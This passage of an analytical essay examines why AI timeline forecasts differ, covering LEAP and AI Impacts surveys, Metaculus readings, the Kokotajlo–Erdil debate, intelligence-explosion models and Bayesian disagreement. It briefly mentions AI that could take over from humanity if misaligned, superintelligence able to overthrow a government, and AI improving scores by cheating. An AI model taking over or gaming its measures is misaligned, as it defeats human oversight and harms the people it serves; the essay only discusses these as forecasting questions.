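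| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts and superforecasters converged. The gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because both groups moved in the same direction and the superforecasters moved further. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

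It is harder to tell whether people within each group converged, because the institute's report compares averages but gives no measure of spread for both dates. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, which hints that the experts did converge. But individual answers moved far more than the averages did, with 15% of participants going up by more than a full level and 11% going down by more than one. Those who went down either came to expect much less of AI during nine months in which it improved quickly, or had never held a firm view.

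### AGI by majority vote

In the same survey, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. It then asked when they will agree, assuming that they do.

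The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming that happens, a median date of 2050. The institute's headline date is therefore conditional. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

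The overall median is around 2057, seven years after the headline date. This is approximate because it treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given them. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. The two groups' conditional medians are only three years apart, while the experts' own 25% and 75% dates are 26 years apart.

Asking what the panel will agree on gives the question a clear way to resolve, but the institute at first misdescribed the answers to an earlier LEAP question of this kind. That question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert said 23% would choose "rapid", and the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) criticised that interpretation.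 A panellist could be certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and also certain that those colleagues will be wrong. The institute corrected the wording. The AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree AGI has arrived, although a panel might take some years to reach that agreement.

Experts, superforecasters and the public made similar forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon on METR's test by the end of 2026, but those forecasts weren't accurate. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

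The groups disagreed much more about when the horizon would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. They expected the horizon to grow 2.3-fold in the last eight months of 2026, then to take at least three more years to grow by about the same factor again. These are medians of separate questions, so possibly no single expert held both views. It still looks as if many panellists extended the trend for the near date and relied on a general sense of caution for the far one.

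### Half doubt, half disagreement

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions in the panel's first surveys, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If every expert had been certain of their own answer, about half of the variation would have remained.

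By the law of total variance, the variance of a pooled forecast is the sum of the forecasters' average individual variance and the variance between their mean forecasts, so the total alone can't show which of them has changed. For example, if a pooled forecast for some milestone has a standard deviation of 10 years, and its variance is split evenly between the two as in LEAP, removing either one would reduce the standard deviation to about 7 years.

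| | Typical person's standard deviation | Spread of people's average dates | Pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 7.1 years | 7.1 years | 10.0 years |
| Everyone becomes twice as sure | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| People's dates draw twice as close | 7.1 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Everyone becomes twice as sure and their dates drift apart | 3.5 | 9.4 | 10.0 |

The pooled figure falls to 7.9 years whether forecasters become more certain or their dates move closer together. In the last case, everyone is twice as confident but the pooled forecast hasn't changed.

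Sometimes an event settles a disagreement. In LEAP's forecasts, reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quartile of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and the bottom quartile gave 30%. According to Todd (2026), AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Once mathematicians confirm the solution, everyone's probability for that question should rise close to 100%. An outsider who had trusted both camps equally should then favour the optimists by 73% to 27%, or by more, since the result came 14 years before the deadline. But the camps can still disagree about AGI, because a pessimist may decide that mathematics was easier for AI than it seemed, without changing the rest of their forecast.

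### Every task, or every job?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. The 2,778 who took part in October 2023 produced the 69-year gap between forecasts of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, explains how these forecasts were obtained.

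They had 1,714 respondents estimate when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a different 774 estimate when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap. Before answering, the second group considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the gap exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

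The answer format also affected the forecasts. On the tasks question, respondents who named a year for each probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date for tasks moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

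In the published graph, the band around the 2023 curve is thinner than the one around the 2022 curve. Grace and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean opinions had converged, because the band is thinner due to a larger sample, which gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) redrew the survey results to show the middle half of individual forecasts. He combined the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median probability at each date. The resulting curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103, but the individual forecasts behind it are very far apart.

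| Full automation feasible by | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 20% | 1% to 60% |
| 2103 | 80% | 25% to 100% |

A quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter thought it more likely than not, a spread that no single curve can show. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found that answers clustered near zero and near certainty, with few in between.

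The choice between averaging forecasts and taking their median matters most when opinion splits like this. Suppose six forecasters are sure that a milestone will arrive in 2035 and four are sure of 2090. The average curve jumps to 60% in 2035 and stays there until 2090, which looks like the forecast of one very uncertain person. The median curve jumps from zero to 100% in 2035, which hides the four later forecasts. Grace and colleagues used averages. Adamczewski preferred medians, with very low confidence that they were an improvement, but was much more confident that any graph should show the range of individual answers.

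### Metaculus comes back to 2032

Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, has asked since August 2020 when the first general AI system will be announced. To count, a single system must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to detect the AI, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car.

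The median was 2032 when the question opened. It rose to 2047 by October 2021, then fell to 2036 at some point between Google's announcement of its PaLM model in April 2022 and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The table continues the record, using Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and copies of the page kept by the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. The dates on the left show when each copy was saved.

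| Reading | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | – | April 2033 | – |
| Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |

After five and a half years and enormous progress in AI, the median was back in the year where it began, and the wait had shrunk from about 12 years to six and a half. The unchanged date can still reflect what forecasters learned, because the milestone's failure to arrive would, on its own, have moved the date later.

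The forecast has not clearly narrowed. The gap between the 25% and 75% dates fell from nearly 16 years to under 12, then rose to 14, shrinking when the median moved earlier and growing when it moved later. In all three full readings, the 75% date was seven or eight times as far away as the 25% date, so relative to how far away the dates were, the crowd was about as unsure in August 2025 as in December 2024. All of these readings predate METR's study of Anthropic.

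Metaculus' median is about 25 years earlier than the overall LEAP median calculated above. Epoch AI, which has pooled many AI timelines, advises extra caution with the pooled results because the forecasts are of slightly different things. LEAP's definition is more demanding in one respect, because it covers far more kinds of work, and Metaculus' is more demanding in another, because it requires a robot. The forecasters also differ. People choose whether to answer on Metaculus, and those who expect AGI soon may be more inclined to do so. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes the same point about Samotsvety, a forecasting team that Lifland helped to lead. It adds that superforecasters earned their reputation on near-term current events, which may be poor preparation for forecasting something radically new.

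Comparing different groups at different times can also make forecasts appear to converge. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* claims that expert medians have "compressed" from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. Even if both dates came from comparable groups, only the median would have shifted, and the experts could still disagree as much as before.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to make forecasters converge by having them argue. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts on various catastrophic risks spent months exchanging forecasts and reasons, with prizes partly for persuading others. They hardly converged: by the end, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and experts gave 45.5%.

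The institute followed this in 2023 with a smaller exercise for 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group were experts, and the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters. After weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

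The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. They expected one of the best they found to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty, so both sides expected to keep disagreeing whatever happened in the next few years. Their forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of the disagreement was apparently about how soon such harm could happen.

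Superforecasters do think AI is likely to cause serious harm. In LEAP's ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62%. Such an event would be far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so these answers are compatible with the earlier ones.

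In 2022, months of debate failed to close the gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for AGI, but by 2026 it had almost disappeared. LEAP's experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050, close to the tournament experts' figure. LEAP's superforecasters gave it 40% by 2047, about double what the tournament's superforecasters had given for 2050. Watching AI improve for four years may have persuaded superforecasters. The comparison is rough, because the tournament figures come from about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts, and LEAP's panel consisted largely of different people. The tests for AGI also differed. The tournament's depended on Bostrom's judgement and LEAP's on that of a majority of its panel, and Bostrom might recognise AGI sooner.

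## Why do short-timeline and long-timeline forecasters read the same evidence differently?

In November 2026 Patel arranged a podcast conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a much shorter argument than the 2022 tournament. They disagreed mainly about whether there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI better than any human expert arrives before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at about 20%, though Erdil's own words were 10–20% over the next three years. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Neither considered the gap between their probabilities huge, and both thought society needed a plan either way.

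Their dates look much further apart. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

### A modest gap in odds, a large gap in dates

Suppose two forecasters disagree only about the chance of an explosion before 2029. If there is no explosion, both give full automation a 4% chance of arriving in each later year, partly because they expect computing power to grow more slowly after 2030. (The 4% is invented, to match Erdil's median.)

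| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median date for full automation |
|---|---|
| 10% | Spring 2043 |
| 20% | Mid-2040 |
| 30% | Spring 2037 |
| 40% | Mid-2033 |
| 45% | Spring 2031 |
| 55% | Before 2029 |

A 55% chance of an explosion is enough to put the median before 2029. A forecaster who gives it 20% needs another 30 percentage points to reach the median, which takes more than eleven years at two or three points a year. The two forecasters can therefore have medians over a decade apart even if they agree completely about how AI would progress without an explosion. Kokotajlo and Erdil surely disagree about other things too, and full automation may be a harder milestone than expert-level AI, but comparing their medians exaggerates their disagreement.

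In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 55% is about 5 to 4. To move Erdil from 20% to roughly Kokotajlo's 55%, evidence would have to be five times as probable if an explosion is coming as if one isn't. If Erdil started from 10%, the evidence would have to be eleven times as probable.

Erdil's forecast has become somewhat earlier over the past two years. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expected AI that could do literally everything a remote worker does to arrive in about 2045. If full automation is at least as hard as that, his median is now at least five years earlier than it was.

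### From better models to better-than-expert AI

Erdil traced the disagreement to belief in a software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. This might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence too weak to make the scenario likely, and said that belief in it also separated Paul Christiano from him. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

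Kokotajlo argues that AI will automate AI research, that progress will then accelerate, probably by a lot, and that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear fairly quickly. Moderate doubts about each step can add up to strong doubt about the conclusion, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. The numbers below are invented, and each is the probability of a step if the steps above it hold.

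| Step | Short-timeline forecaster | Long-timeline forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research early enough | 80% | 60% |
| Progress then accelerates enormously | 80% | 55% |
| AI overtakes experts in every field before 2029 | 85% | 60% |
| All three | 54% | 20% |
| All three, once the first is certain | 68% | 33% |

The last row shows what happens if new evidence proves to both forecasters that AI is about to automate AI research. Both update correctly and now think an explosion is much more likely. But the gap between them is still 35 percentage points, because the evidence concerned only the first step.

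METR's study of Anthropic is partly evidence of this kind. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the study strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. To assess the second claim, Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages.

| Stage | Relevant finding | Davidson's new view of the stage |
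|---|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Labour grew quickly while capability rose by about two years' worth of normal progress | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour means more research in total, even with fixed computing power | Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute | Slightly stronger |
| More research makes AI more capable | Some of the speed-up probably came from progress getting easier | A bit stronger |

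A sceptic about the first stage still has to explain the faster progress in the study. If AI did not supply much extra labour, one possible explanation is that each unit of research now achieves more, which would strengthen the third stage. The sceptic can reject both explanations only if other inputs, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, grew unusually fast, as Tadepalli suspects computing power did.

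Whether the loop accelerates depends on all three stages together. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability multiplies research labour by 2ᵃ, each doubling of labour multiplies research effort by 2ᵇ, and each doubling of all the effort spent so far yields c doublings of capability. Then:

g = a × b × c

time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before = 2^((1 − g) ÷ c)

Progress accelerates if g is above 1 and slows if it is below. A forecaster who believes that a is 1.5, b is 0.5 and c is 1.2 gets a g of 0.9, so each doubling should take about 6% longer than the last. If the study persuades this forecaster that a is 2, g rises to 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and the forecaster expects an explosion. A second forecaster agrees about everything except b, which they put at 0.4. The same study raises their g from 0.72 to 0.96, which is below 1, so they still expect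 progress to slow.

### Waiting for experiments

The two forecasters in that example disagree about the second stage, where Davidson thinks the study adds least. The study counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power grows faster too. Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, but the study doesn't test this more moderate view.

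Suppose a research project takes eight weeks of people's work and two weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the work 6 times as fast, the project takes 3.3 weeks instead of ten, a speed-up of 3. However fast the work becomes, the project can't take less than two weeks. The table compares this with Cotra's equal-weights formula, which sets no limit on the speed-up.

| How much faster AI makes the work | Speed-up with two weeks of waiting | Speed-up under Cotra's formula |
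|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 times | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 5.0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the formulas give nearly the same rate of progress, with the one that has a limit slightly faster. Nobody can use today's data to choose between them, because estimates of how much faster researchers now work range from about 1.3 times to 12 times. The formulas differ greatly only at speed-ups that no company has reached. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speed-up, which the formula with the limit rules out and the other allows.

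METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Davidson counts this as only slight evidence against one, since METR wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several candidates. Davidson also suggests that some improvements in method may work only in larger training runs, which the study doesn't rule out. A company that couldn't enlarge its runs would then miss those improvements, no matter how many automated researchers it had.

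However, a limit on experiments would only weakly support a date as late as 2040. Even a fivefold speed-up would fit ten years of research into two, and Davidson expects automation to make progress much faster, whether or not progress keeps accelerating. A forecaster who accepts that AI will soon automate AI research but still expects a long wait needs to identify an obstacle that faster AI research wouldn't remove.

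### Data from outside the laboratory

Tadepalli describes such an obstacle. In the AI Futures Model, the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI is another stretch of AI research, so any evidence that AI research is accelerating moves its forecast of TED-AI earlier. People with long timelines usually reject that assumption because they think AI will need data from other fields, which AI researchers can't produce however fast they work. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings are about equally probable whichever side is right about this step.

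*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives some evidence for the other side. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years, to see which explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better data explained more, but this doesn't clearly support the data bottleneck, because the data had improved mainly through better methods of filtering it and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in anything else, so an AI that replaced them could do it too.

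This is good evidence about pre-training on existing text. It is weaker evidence about skills that people have barely written down, such as how an experienced manager handles a failing project, because there may be little text to filter. Kokotajlo expects faster research to produce AI that learns quickly from all kinds of experience, as people do, and so needs much less data for these skills too. Automated researchers can look for a missing idea, but if AI needs years of records that nobody has collected, they will have to wait for someone to collect them. People already learn from little data, so it is possible. This supports Kokotajlo's view in the long run but doesn't show that anyone will find the method by 2029.

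### Tasks that nobody can mark

Another proposed bottleneck is that AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use checkable tasks. When Kapoor and his colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

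Patel argues that AI research is itself mostly checkable. A company can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods developed to improve one measure also tend to improve others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also works well for writing text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

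Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel answers, thinks this skips the hard part, which is defining a score that captures a vague goal and that AI can't improve by cheating. Wu considers that most of the work of building AGI. Patel's examples show that good measures exist and that progress on them has spread widely. But when recent models designed tests, METR's staff found none of them useful, which is a failure at the task Wu describes. Wu's objection therefore looks strong as a description of AI in late 2026, but it may not hold for long, because descriptions of what AI can't do have often become outdated within a few months.

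Patel accepts that AI is uneven. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he argues that GPT-6 does almost everything better than GPT-3, which was also narrow. If automated research compressed the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, he expects the result would be about as general as people are, even if each intermediate model had odd gaps. A long-timeline forecaster can accept the comparison with GPT-3 but deny that the compression will happen, which returns the disagreement to Erdil's original doubt.

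### Laboratories and hospitals

Some apparent disagreement about AI timelines is about what happens after AI reaches the milestone being forecast. Kapoor and colleagues call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace at which AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

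This bottleneck can't delay TED-AI, which AI Futures Project defines by what AI is able to do. One forecaster could predict TED-AI in 2028 and another the end of most diseases in 2045, and both could be right. Kapoor and colleagues say that many people who expect superintelligence think it will remove such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues treat the obstacles as problems to work on, and ask whether simulated tests or regulatory reform could speed up drug testing. That is a better question than whether trials are slow, although some delays will remain after any reform, because no computer can tell a regulator today how trial patients will be doing in five years.

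Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology is mostly about adoption, so news about models has limited bearing on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers persuaded by the disappointment over GPT-5 might not understand the thesis. They were turning down support that the evidence didn't justify, which is unusual in this debate. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would be little reason to reject the thesis.

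### What mathematics did to Patel's forecast

Patel used to have long timelines, and earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

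He cites METR's study and the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The companies' figures show how much they use AI, which is easier to measure than how much it helps.

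AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change his mind. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 it could barely solve any problems from a school competition, and in 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

Toby Ord pointed out that AI was automating proofs, with very little sign that it could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel drew the opposite lesson from this, because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and he thinks AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, so a long list of proved conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas an AI company mainly wants training recipes that work and would find a long list of them extremely valuable.

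According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes the transformer could have been invented two years earlier, because many of the ingredients were already known. Patel thinks this sort of discovery takes persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, and that AI has become very good at making such discoveries in mathematics.

The comparison is more persuasive about finding ideas than about testing them. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company may have to spend weeks training a large model on many chips to learn whether a new recipe improves it. Someone who already believed that experiments were the bottleneck would therefore have little reason to change a forecast for AI research after a major success in mathematics.

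### How one result can create a disagreement

Suppose two forecasters both start by giving an explosion a 20% chance. The first thinks mathematics and AI research need nearly the same skills, and so considers the recent proofs 60% likely if an explosion is coming and 15% likely otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 4. The second thinks the skills are mostly separate, and considers the proofs 35% likely if an explosion is coming and 30% likely otherwise, a ratio of about 1.2.

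| | Before the proofs | After them |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are nearly the same | 20% | 50% |
| The skills are mostly separate | 20% | 23% |

The two forecasters agreed before the evidence arrived and are 27 points apart afterwards. Both applied Bayes' theorem correctly, and neither ignored any evidence. They had always disagreed about how mathematics relates to AI research, but that disagreement didn't affect their forecasts until AI became good at mathematics.

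A result that both sides expect does little to settle their dispute. Erdil, whose median is late, still predicts that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Suppose Kokotajlo's view implies a 95% chance that AI will beat the games, and Erdil's implies 80%. If AI then beats every game, an outsider who was undecided between the two should raise their confidence in Kokotajlo's view only from 50% to 54%, even though the result might rightly astonish people who had never thought about AI.

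### When opinions have to merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, people who start with different beliefs and see the same evidence must end up making the same forecasts. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets out the proof. Two people watch the same endless stream of data. P and Q are the probabilities that each gives to every possible stream. If P never gives zero probability to something that Q considers possible, then the person who believes Q should be certain that, as the data accumulate:

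largest difference between their probabilities for any future event → 0

If neither forecaster rules out anything the other considers possible, both should be certain that their opinions will merge as they see more of the same evidence. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this condition as agreement about which events are possible.

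The proof tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to the data seen so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio settles at a positive number. Their predictions must therefore converge, because if they still differed, new data would keep fitting one person's predictions better than the other's and the ratio would keep changing.

The condition is stricter than it sounds because it covers the whole endless stream. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Both accept that any run of a thousand tosses could happen, but no run will change either person's mind. If the first person had instead allowed a 1% chance that the figure was 60%, and it was, enough tosses would have brought them into agreement.

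Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil is certain in this way. Erdil gives an explosion a chance of at least 10%, and Kokotajlo accepts that one may not come. The theorem offers some hope that they would eventually agree, but no limit on how long that would take. In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%. The true rate is 65%. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias.) After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart, but their probabilities for some claims about the coin's long-run behaviour still differ by 23 points. By QuantEcon's approximation, reducing that gap to 5 points would take nearly 14,000 tosses.

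Each AI milestone arrives only once, and until then forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence, such as benchmark scores and staff surveys, whose meaning they also dispute. Economists have shown that people who are unsure how to interpret a signal may never agree about what lies behind it, even after seeing an infinite series of identical signals. Endless high benchmark scores, for example, could mean that AI's abilities are broad or that benchmarks measure something narrow, and a forecaster can't tell which from more scores of the same kind.

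### Eighteen years of economic forecasts

Professional economists are a useful comparison because they forecast the same things every year and then learn the outcomes. In *Why do forecasters disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) studied monthly forecasts of American economic growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008. A typical month included about 26 forecasters, who made their predictions up to 24 months before the end of the year being forecast. The table gives the standard deviation across forecasters, in percentage points.

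| Months before the end of the year | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Economic forecasters disagreed most about the distant future, which suggests that they had different long-run averages in mind. If they had disagreed mainly because they had different information, they should have disagreed least that far ahead. News about this month's economy has little bearing on growth two years away, so they would all have fallen back on the same average.

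Patton and Timmermann tested this with a model that allowed for both causes. They found that differences in forecasters' prior beliefs or models played a significant role, but differences in information did not. The model fitted the growth forecasts well but failed for inflation, where forecasters disagreed more in the last few months than either cause could explain. The data also couldn't show whether forecasters' long-run averages differed because they used different equations or because they relied on different periods of history.

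These differences also persisted. In forecasts made more than a year ahead, a forecaster in the most optimistic third on growth had a 66% chance of being in that third again the following year, twice what would be expected by chance. The disagreement did not shrink over the 18 years, and more experienced forecasters disagreed with each other roughly as much as less experienced ones did.

Forecasters could find it harder to agree about AI than about economic growth, because AI progress has no obvious long-run average to return to. They are also still waiting for their first outcome, while the economists saw 18. But agreement could also be easier, because a single observation of AI research running without people would probably be far more informative than one more year of growth figures. In the meantime, Kokotajlo and Erdil are unlikely to agree just by sharing what they have read. Like the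 economists, they will probably agree about a date as it approaches. By the start of 2029, they should both know whether an explosion has happened, but if it hasn't, they may still disagree about the 2030s.

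## How wide should a timeline distribution be?

Kokotajlo and Erdil probably won't agree until the date is close, so everyone else has to decide before then how wide a range of dates to take seriously. In the essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should adopt a forecast that covers both short and long timelines instead of choosing between them. His own forecast, from early 2026, had a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away.

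One of Ord's reasons for favoring a wide distribution is that informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree see the matter more clearly, although among equals that happens about half the time. The other reason is that many well-known forecasters have wide distributions. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. He thinks a smart policymaker who heard this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when TED-AI would arrive. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but prefers it to a summary of "four years", which most listeners would take to mean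 between three and five.

Kokotajlo is now a weaker example, because his August forecast for the Automated Coder was only three years wide. The argument from disagreement doesn't depend on any one forecaster, but it does depend on how much people should defer to each other. Greenblatt, replying to Ord, agreed that forecasts should span a wide range, but gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. Allowing for other experts' opinions made his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but it hardly changed these numbers, because he usually states something close to his unadjusted view. He does this so that people who defer to him aren't deferring to an average of everyone else.

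Some readers objected to Ord's milestone, which is dramatic change to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader found it plausible that AI capable of taking over would come years after the other two. Another replied that AI capable of the other two would be doing so much AI research that AI capable of taking over would soon follow. If the first reader is right, some of the width of Ord's distribution comes from a loose definition, and no evidence about AI could remove that part.

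### Growth that cannot last

The opposing case puts much of the probability before about 2030. AI has improved because companies keep multiplying their computing power, spending and research staff, and none of these can keep multiplying for long. Nobody knows how much effective compute a given milestone needs. If each further tenfold increase is about equally likely to be the one that reaches it, then:

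hazard rate ≈ chance per tenfold increase × tenfold increases per year

If each tenfold increase brings an 18% chance of reaching the milestone, and there is one such increase a year, the hazard rate is 18% a year. If growth slows to one tenfold increase every four and a half years, the hazard rate falls to 4% a year, even though the chance per tenfold increase is unchanged.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what this would do to METR's trend. In their model, better methods come from experiments, and experiments need computing power. A slowdown therefore hurts twice, and time horizons grow in proportion to computing power:

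future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

They tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share their methods but differ in training compute. Horizons rose with compute at a roughly steady rate, levelling off slightly at the highest levels of compute. They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress needed comes after the slowdown. For the same reason, the slowdown pushes back the late dates in a forecast more than the early ones, which widens the forecast.

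Those particular dates are outdated. If the best models can now handle tasks of about a work week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach one-month tasks in two doublings, around the middle of 2027. The stretching still applies to anything AI has not reached by 2028. The model also rules out, by assumption, the possibility Kokotajlo takes most seriously, that AI research done by AI keeps progress going without more chips.

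The invented forecast below has a high hazard rate for three years, followed by a slowdown.

| Year | Hazard rate | Chance of arrival that year, seen from the start of 2027 | Median if the milestone has not arrived by the start of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% | Late 2030 |
| 2028 | 18% | 15% | Early 2034 |
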